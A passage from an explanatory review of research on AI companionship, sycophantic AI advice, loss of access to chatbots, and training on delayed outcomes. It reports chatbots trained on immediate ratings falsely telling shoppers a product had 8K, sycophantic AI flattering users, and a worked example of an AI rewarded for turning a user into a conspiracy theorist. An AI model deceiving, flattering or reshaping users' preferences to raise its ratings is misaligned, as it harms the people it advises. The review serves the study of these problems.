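In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly an AI was by using a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a trait. The "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while those at the other extreme were cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and half discussed government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

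After the first conversation, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen about as fast as ratings of the cold ones had risen. If both trends had continued linearly, the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings of single conversations, which developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking AI later. Within the four weeks, though, the version users rated more engaging at the start was still the one they found more engaging at the end.

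The other measures are less favourable to the friendly AI. Each conversation with it left people in a slightly better mood than one with a cold version, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Users of the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. The sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI.

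Sadness at an ending isn't necessarily a sign of harm, since friendships also lose their novelty as people become more attached. Kirk and colleagues are concerned because users felt less understood over the month and their attachment brought no measurable benefit. After four weeks, friendliness made no clear difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, or to one of loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on the first measure was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but very small average effects over the month.

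About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, a pattern that an average can hide. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. They treat the pattern as a possible early sign of dependence, but it is based on a few weeks of ratings and isn't a diagnosis.

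The topic of conversation mattered too. Emotional conversations were more engaging at first, but after a month the people who had them scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on emotional health than those who had discussed policy. Compared with people who had only a single session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. This comparison is weak because Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people at random between the two trials, but it suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

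### Advice and flattery

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

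The advice would have seemed slightly harmful if judged on the day, but the trial found no difference three weeks later. At least part of the early gap arose because talking about hobbies cheered people up. Everyone in the trial had an AI conversation, so the trial can't show whether the advice left people worse off than no conversation would have.

At the follow-up, about 75% of those who received personal advice said they had acted on it, and the share stayed above 60% even for the most consequential suggestions. The benefits or harms of some of these actions may take much longer than three weeks to appear. The early dip resembles the baker's first weeks after a candid answer, but the trial ended too soon to show whether a gain like hers would follow. It also didn't compare candid advice with reassurance.

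The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closer to that comparison. The researchers recruited 1,400 Americans and analysed results from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Over three weeks, those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, chosen because uncritical approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

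After each conversation, users of the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

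The verdict changes here partly because time passed and partly because the researchers asked about the rest of the users' lives, where the harm appeared. Users still felt good after each conversation, so a rating of the conversation would have favoured the sycophantic AI in the third week as well as the first. Some of the harm was visible almost at once. In another of the researchers' experiments, right after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

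The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had preregistered that measure as exploratory. They also found no difference in emotional well-being. The trial is better evidence that ratings miss some effects than that sycophancy seriously damages relationships.

Myra Cheng and colleagues had already found a similar split within single conversations in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Participants preferred sycophantic replies, but those replies made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict or to make amends. We can't expect a user's rating to reflect this harm, because much of it falls on the other person in the quarrel.

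Some evidence goes against that finding. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the team that ran the three-week trial found that users of a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of a neutral one. Intentions also may not predict what people do. Someone who doesn't intend to apologize on Monday may still do so on Friday, and only a longer study could count such apologies.

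Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether an AI affects people differently when it knows about them. For five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or one with neither. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions. Willingness then rose in every group, and the gap narrowed considerably. A study of a single session would have made personalisation look worse than it did by the fifth day. The reason for the early gap is unclear, because the AI with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. Its instructions differed from those of the ordinary version, which could explain the gap.

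Most of the other changes had little to do with personalisation. Users in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day and found it more useful. People who used the ordinary version or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those whose AI had a questionnaire profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the profile made the AI seem more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't show that the conversations caused the discomfort.

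### Why some trials find benefits

The best results come from a trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks students how they feel and recommends activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students to either the app or a waiting list for six weeks. At week 4, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations that grew to 0.33 by week 6. They also became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging. The app had no clear effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

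Julian De Freitas, one of the researchers in that trial, had earlier led the studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and it continued to do so when participants used the chatbot over a week. Participants underestimated how much it would help.

In contrast, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. They asked 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support, but by day 21 this difference had disappeared. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app, while 62% of the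 games group had kept playing, so Replika was, if anything, less habit-forming than the games. But only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would probably miss any effect much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations, such as the 0.20 difference in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial.

Duration doesn't explain the disagreement well, since researchers found benefits after one week and after six, but none after three or four. Duration may still matter for a particular product. The gains from Flourish built up gradually, so a trial that stopped after two weeks might have missed them.

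The choice of outcome explains more of the difference between the trials' results. Cachia and colleagues found improvements in positive feelings and belonging but not in depression or anxiety. Kirk and colleagues combined depression and anxiety with general well-being in a single score, which could hide an improvement in positive feelings alone. The trials largely agree that a few weeks of using an AI makes little average difference to symptoms of illness in people who are mostly well.

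Results also depend on the comparison group. Students on a waiting list know they have received nothing, and those with a new app may report feeling better because they expect to. Guingrich and Graziano gave their comparison group a daily activity, which is a harder test. A trial with no comparison group shows even less. Guingrich and Graziano cite one in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and became slightly less lonely. ChatGPT may not have caused that change, since students on the Flourish waiting list also became less lonely as the term went on.

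Financial ties are another reason for caution. Two of the Flourish researchers work for the company that makes the app, and De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. The research team registered the trial in advance, and researchers without ties to the company recruited the students and collected the data. These steps reduce the opportunity for bias but don't eliminate it.

The most interesting explanation is the app's purpose. Flourish encourages users to do something with other people, whereas a relationship-seeking AI is designed to be company. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to Flourish or an ordinary chatbot.

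| Trial | Length | Comparison | Early result | Later result | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Friendly or cold AI | Friendly AI more engaging, better mood | Smaller lead, more distress at parting, no gain in health | From better to mixed |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One talk, then 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Advice slightly worse | No difference | From slightly worse to equal |
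| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Users feel better and more understood | Same after each talk, but less satisfaction with other people | Yes, if the evaluator asks about other people |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Personalised or ordinary AI | Less willingness to take personalised advice | Narrower gap | From worse towards equal |
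| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | More desire for company | No difference | From a small effect to none |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Flourish or waiting list | Similar at the start | More positive feelings, less loneliness | Benefit grows |

### When people lose access to an AI

Researchers can also study how AI affects its users by having them stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks. Over the two weeks, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Time spent working did not differ measurably between the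 groups.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The two-week group now also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, which they hadn't at the end of the break. An evaluator who stopped at two weeks would have missed those effects. However, only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered the later survey, so the remaining participants may not have been comparable. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less, so the later result may not be a lasting effect of the break alone.

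These results need not conflict with the Flourish trial. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. People may have less reason to talk to someone when an assistant answers every question than when an app suggests a conversation.

Losing a companion without warning is very different from giving up a work tool for money. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company closed or changed an AI that people used for companionship. They compared posts in the relevant Reddit communities before and after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several kinds of expressed distress rose more when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

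These figures describe communities, not individuals. Upset people have more reason to post, which could exaggerate the initial rise. If the posts later became calmer, the upset users might have recovered or left the community.

When the companion app Soulmate closed, the researcher Jaime Banks collected responses from 58 users. Many described the closure as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. According to Scientific American, users had a few days' notice and could say goodbye. In July 2026, new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence led two large chatbot services to withdraw their companion features. One user interviewed in Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* had modelled a chatbot on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She was overcome with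 grief when it disappeared, even though it had made her cling to the past, and she paid for a replacement on another service.

Whether the withdrawal harmed her depends on what happens next. She might grieve for a month and then finally get over the real man, in which case her welfare would change much as the baker's did after the candid answer. Or she might spend a year searching for substitutes. No published study appears to have followed the same users from the loss of an AI companion to recovery, so nobody knows which outcome is more common. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which examines protests over the loss of GPT-4o, notes that there is little research even on how people experience such losses. It would be a guess to assume that people who lose a chatbot recover the way widows and widowers do.

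Believing that a change can be reversed may slow recovery. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analyses online communities of companion users and finds that people who thought a change was reversible became stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while users who had chosen to end the relationship showed more sense of closure. The colostomy patients similarly adapted less well while they could still hope for a reversal. Warning people of a definite ending seems to help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who knew an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly.

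### What a few weeks can't show about a year

How much a small effect adds up to over a year depends on whether it lasts. The sycophantic AI lowered social satisfaction by an average of 0.19 points over three weeks. If the gap stayed the same for a year, the cumulative loss would be about 10 point-weeks. If it faded steadily to nothing over the next three weeks, the loss would be less than 1 point-week. The trial's results are compatible with either outcome, or with a gap that keeps growing.

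Some effects of AI use may build up slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. One explanation is that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines and replaces their habit of asking others for help. But early users may differ from later ones in other ways, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't assign how long people had been using ChatGPT.

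Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose some kind of AI use causes a severe crisis in one user in a thousand each year. In a four-week trial of 2,000 people, the expected number of cases would be about 0.15, so researchers would most likely see none. Ethical safeguards in trials make such cases rarer still. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants could read them, and warn that their results may not apply to vulnerable people or to long and intense use.

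Participants in these trials also used AI much less than the users who prompt the most concern. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for five to ten minutes a day, while another of the Chinese users who spoke to Sixth Tone had talked to her companion for more than five hours a day. Observational studies can include such people. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study in which Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. But people often turn to an AI companion when they are lonely or have just lost a partner, so even with a careful comparison, researchers may mistake earlier problems for effects of the AI.

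A year-long trial would have its own practical problems. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, about 9% of the people who began the conversations dropped out within four weeks. At that rate, only about 30% would remain after a year, and those who had become bored or distressed might leave first. The AI would probably also be out of date. The sycophancy experiments, run in early 2026, used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

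## Can training on later outcomes correct a short horizon?

Training on later outcomes can correct a short horizon when the outcome is easy to check, such as whether a television has the feature a shopper asked for. In experiments with such outcomes, AI advisers trained on ratings given after the outcome misled people much less than advisers trained on ratings from before it. Outcomes that take months are harder to train on, because developers have to simulate them or predict them from early signs. In both cases, someone must also decide which later outcome counts.

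### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, appeared in its final published version in July 2026. It changes what the evaluator knows when she gives her rating:

1. The assistant answers a user's questions.
2. The user, who may be simulated, decides what to do.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what will happen next, simulates the result of that decision.
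4. An evaluator sees both the conversation and the result, and gives her judgement. Developers then train the assistant on such judgements, as in ordinary RLHF.

The simulation spares real people from living through bad advice just so that they can rate it.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three televisions, but the customer can't. A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the simulated customer chose it. Such a customer has good reason to give a high rating before the television arrives, and a low one if it turns out not to have 8K. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

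Liang and colleagues also score how well the customer actually did, which they call true utility. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest available price for such a product divided by the price she paid. If B lacks 8K, C scores 1 and A scores 0.77.

### Why a simulation can help even when it is wrong

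Suppose the true chance that B has 8K is 20%, but the chatbot's assurance makes the customer 90% sure. On her forecast, buying B has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. On the true odds, it is −0.6. Foresight feedback rewards the chatbot based on her forecast, so the chatbot can get a higher reward by making her overconfident.

In hindsight simulation, the world model determines the outcome, rather than the customer's beliefs. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that nothing the chatbot tells the customer affects whether the simulated television has 8K. If the world model wrongly put the chance of 8K at 40%, buying B would score −0.2. That score is inaccurate but still negative, and the chatbot could not raise it by persuading the customer. A simulation can therefore help even when it comes from the AI's own model of the world.

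Hindsight simulation removes the reward for distorting a forecast, but it doesn't correct the simulation's own mistakes. If the world model put the chance at 95%, recommending B would score 0.90 and recommending C about 0.72, so training would favour the wrong television. The evaluator still sees the conversation, so a charming manner could raise her rating even when it can't change the outcome.

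The formal result concerns how much an evaluator misses when the simulation stops after $N$ steps. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor and each step's reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, leaving out the later steps changes the difference in utility between two ways of answering by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

This limit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. With a long enough simulation, the evaluator therefore chooses almost as she would if she had seen the whole future. The proof assumes that her preferences are fixed and that the better an outcome is for her, the more likely she is to choose it, according to the same kind of formula that reward models use.

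How long is long enough depends on the discount factor. With a weekly factor of 0.95, the limit falls below the difference between the best and worst possible week after about 58 weeks. With a weekly factor of about 0.9994, which matches the Treasury's rate of 3% a year, this takes roughly 250 years. These are worst cases, and most advice has no effects that last for centuries. The theorem takes the discount factor as given, so a developer can't use it to decide how much the distant future should matter.

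### Three simulated advice services

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each case, the chatbot had access to the price and eight features of three options. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and kept 1,200 other cases for testing.

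They trained the chatbots with two methods, PPO and DPO. PPO follows the standard RLHF steps described earlier, in which the chatbot writes new answers and a reward model scores them. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. The table shows the shopping results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

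| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Hindsight, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Hindsight, chatbot's own world model | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Hindsight, larger world model | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. PPO produced a larger gap between the two than DPO, so the stage in which the chatbot writes new answers and learns which ones score well may make the problem worse.

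Hindsight removed most of the gap, even when the small chatbot served as its own world model. But utility rose only to 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, and satisfaction fell by more than half a point. In the restaurant and course settings, which used a different small chatbot, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight improved utility.

### What happened with real people

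The researchers then recruited 200 Americans and randomly assigned them to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

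| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their first ratings would have found almost no difference. The ratings for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were not significantly correlated with how well its customers did, but the other chatbot's were, because its satisfied customers had more often bought the right product.

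These results are strong evidence that a rating given before the outcome can reward false assurances, but much weaker evidence about long horizons. Liang and colleagues call the second rating "long-term" satisfaction, but the median participant completed the whole study in just under five minutes. The delayed outcome was a single fact about a television that participants did not have to live with.

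Training on shopping alone also changed how the chatbots behaved on other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, average accuracy on questions designed to detect made-up information was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. The model refused to reveal private email addresses in 62%, 58% and 71% of cases respectively. Sycophancy, measured by how far answers shifted with a user's stated preferences, changed less, from 68.5% originally to 70.0% after immediate feedback and 66.7% after hindsight training. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, question-answering accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 with immediate feedback and was 0.58 with hindsight. Learning to mislead shoppers seems to have made the model slightly less reliable in general, and learning not to mislead them seems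 to have made it more reliable.

### What the customer never finds out

A customer can know exactly how her purchase turned out and still not know that she could have done better. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only A met her requirement, and she bought it.

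Her dishwasher has adjustable racks, so she has no reason to complain. She doesn't know that she overpaid by $180, because the simulation showed her only the product she bought. Liang and colleagues call this "partial hindsight", and call it "oracle hindsight" when the evaluator gets the full set of information. Partial hindsight is closer to real life. The baker might learn how her year went after a reassuring answer (her welfare path), but not how it would have gone after a candid one (the baseline).

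Another way to get later feedback is to use what real users write next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a model that re-evaluates its answer after seeing the user's follow-up message. If someone asks for a yes or no, receives an explanation and complains, the model assigns a lower probability to the words of the explanation once it has seen the complaint, and training discourages them. This requires no simulation, but the horizon ends at the next message. A baker who is happily reassured may reply only to say thank you, so the method can miss harm that appears later.

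### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Economists often face the same problem when they evaluate a policy whose effects take years. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. The method uses a trial that has recorded only early results so far, along with an older set of records that includes both the early measures and the late outcome, but not who received the treatment.

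Let $Y$ be the late outcome, $S$ the early measures and $X$ what the researchers knew about each person beforehand. The surrogate index is the average late outcome of people in the older records with the same $S$ and $X$:

$$I(S,X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X].$$

In a randomised trial, researchers estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the control group's average index from the treated group's. In the simplest case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the older records and add up the results.

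The estimate is correct only if the treatment affects the late outcome $Y$ only through the early measures $S$, so that once researchers know $S$ and $X$, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help them predict $Y$. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the trial as in the older records.

Suppose a developer wants to predict bakers' monthly profits a year after they receive advice, and the only early measure is their confidence after one month. In the older records, each extra point of confidence brings £40 more profit a month, because bolder bakers win more orders. Reassuring answers raise confidence by two points, so the predicted gain is £80 a month. But reassured bakers also leave their prices too low, which costs them £120 a month, so the true effect is a loss of £40 a month. Recording whether each baker raised her prices within the first month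 could correct the prediction.

The older records can also mislead if something else causes both the early and the late results. Bakers may be confident because their businesses are thriving, in which case confidence produced by flattery won't bring in £40 a point. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden cause can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with hidden causes.

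Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, a randomised trial had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers tried to predict that result from early data, using records from three other places to link early and late outcomes.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
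|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Someone with six quarters of data who assumed the effect would continue unchanged would have overestimated it by more than 80%, because it later faded. The index was almost exactly right, but with only one quarter of data it was less accurate than the simple average.

Most of that precision comes from the assumption that the early measures carry the whole effect. When Athey and colleagues dropped that assumption, the same six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. They could check the assumption in Riverside because they had the nine-year results, and they found no clear violation after six quarters. A researcher who is still waiting for the late outcome can't run that check, so Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that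 have predicted late outcomes in past studies. AI developers have no such library for advice, and they would have to follow some users for a year or more to start one.

An index is also riskier as a training target than as a test. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which may predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative. Clickbait gets clicks without purchases. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, so an AI trained on an index could well learn the equivalent of clickbait. The risk is lower when a developer uses the index only to compare finished models, because those models were not trained to raise it.

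### How "long-term value" came to mean retention

Online platforms have tried for years to judge changes by more than their short-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical platform experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. The paper's standard problem is to use one week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users in six months.

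The experts largely agreed that a change which looks good in the short run rarely turns out badly in the long run. Netflix researchers studied 200 of the company's experiments in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). According to Sigerson and colleagues, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. But Sigerson and colleagues also describe some clear reversals:

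| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | People spent less time on Facebook | They spent more time after a year |
| Facebook switched off some quality filters, including one against clickbait | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
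| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

This is some evidence against assuming that short horizons usually give the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about AI advice, because the reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality, and a flattering answer is more like clickbait than a new page layout. Some reversals also took much longer than two months to appear. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also acknowledge that long-running experiments aren't typical, because teams usually end experiments with very large effects early.

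These experiments measured how much people used a service, both early and late. Companies often treat continued use, or retention, as a sign that the service is good for its users. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) cites better retention as an example of long-term user satisfaction, just after explaining that a larger user base with more "stickiness" has more potential to make money. Spotify's approach, described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), assumes that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form listening habits, and uses a "stickiness" model to forecast how strong those habits will be. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest's developers worry that chasing immediate engagement could hurt "long-term user value", but they also aim for retention.

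A reasonable argument for training on later outcomes is that retention can reveal harms that users notice and can escape by leaving. Some of Bing's users left when the service disappointed them, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare.

It works much less well for an adviser. The baker who gets a candid answer may fix her prices and never need to ask again, while the reassured baker may come back every week because her business is still struggling, so retention would favour reassurance. The people who became less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants also kept using them less, which a retention measure would record as a failure. Denton and colleagues note that some platforms have tried to measure well-being by asking users, but that optimising for it remains unsolved.

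### How far ahead, and by whose values?

Even a simulation that forecasts perfectly can train an adviser to give the wrong answer if it stops too soon. With the baker's cumulative scores, training would favour reassurance if the simulation ran for six weeks and candour if it ran for 26.

Running every simulation for longer isn't a complete solution, because errors accumulate. If a simulation had a 95% chance of getting each week broadly right, independently of the others, it would get all 26 weeks right only about a quarter of the time. Liang and colleagues accept that their method may be too simple for long chains of causes, and that people can value the same outcome differently. A developer could check simulations against follow-ups with real users and extend the horizon only as far as the predictions remain accurate. That would limit the errors but leave out any harm that appears later.

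Developers also have to choose which values the simulated evaluator uses. Suppose the baker gives up her business after the candid answer and later stops wanting one. Given the same simulated year, a model told to judge by what she wanted when she asked may rate the answer low, while one told to judge as she would a year later may rate it high. Liang and colleagues avoid this choice in their theory by assuming that her preferences stay fixed, which also leaves out the possibility that an AI could earn a better rating by changing them.

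## Could a long horizon reward an AI for changing the people it affects?

In theory, it could. An AI rewarded according to people's ratings over a long period may do best by making those people easier to please. A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but not all, because some ways of changing people increase the AI's reward immediately. The evidence comes mainly from worked examples and small simulations rather than observations of real users.

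### When an AI can change the person who rates it

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single fixed reward function, which is a rule that scores every action in every situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind a person could be in. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

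$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle.$$

- $S$ is the set of possible situations in the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible states of mind. Each one, $\theta$, includes the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her ratings.
- $A$ is the set of actions the AI can take.
- $T$ gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the AI's action.
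- $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give to action $a$ when it leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$.

The AI's action can change the person as well as the world, and the changed person may score the same action differently. The framework doesn't determine whose score should count, so someone has to choose.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he changes back if the AI stops showing them.

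| AI's action | Score from Bob as he was | Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{RT}=\sum_{k=1}^{H}R_{\theta_k}(s_k,a_k,s'_k).$$

Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and +100 at each later step, while doing nothing scores +10 at every step. If the AI optimises over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so it leaves him alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor, it chooses to influence him whenever the factor is above 0.55.

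Those three steps score −300 by Bob's original values. He gives high ratings only because the AI has changed him into someone who would not object.

Carroll and colleagues define influence using a baseline much like the one used for harm. The baseline is how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing, and any departure from it counts as influence. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it causes such a departure. The definition includes side effects, so an AI can have the incentive without representing the person's values at all.

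### Why a short horizon doesn't solve the problem

An AI that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it might still serve clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader scores clickbait 10 and ordinary news 8. One piece of clickbait permanently disillusions her, and she then scores clickbait 2 and news 3. The example comes from Carroll and colleagues, but these numbers are only illustrative. A system with a one-step horizon chooses clickbait for its higher immediate score. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait and then switching to news scores 37, while showing news throughout scores 80.

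The longer horizon counts the loss of trust only if it happens before the horizon ends. A system planning for exactly ten steps does best by showing news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 82, because the disillusionment comes after the last step. If the system plans several steps ahead each time it chooses, it never reaches a last step and keeps showing news.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of lengthening the horizon:

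- **More kinds of influence become possible.** If it takes ten steps to make someone dependent on a service, training with a five-step horizon can't teach an AI the whole strategy.
- **More kinds become worthwhile.** The AI could influence Bob in a single step, but this pays only if the horizon is long enough to collect his later ratings.
- **More costs become visible.** The reader's disillusionment counts against clickbait only if the horizon includes it.

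A longer horizon can reduce one harm in a product while encouraging another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But they warn that the same change could make it profitable to encourage addictive use, which takes longer to develop. They consider it an open question whether current recommender systems have learned harmful long-term strategies.

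There also isn't always a single threshold beyond which influence is the better choice. In another of their examples, influence scores −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by a point each step after that, while doing nothing scores 1 at every step. Influence is better only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They construct a contrived case, too, in which the better choice alternates forever depending on whether the horizon is odd or even.

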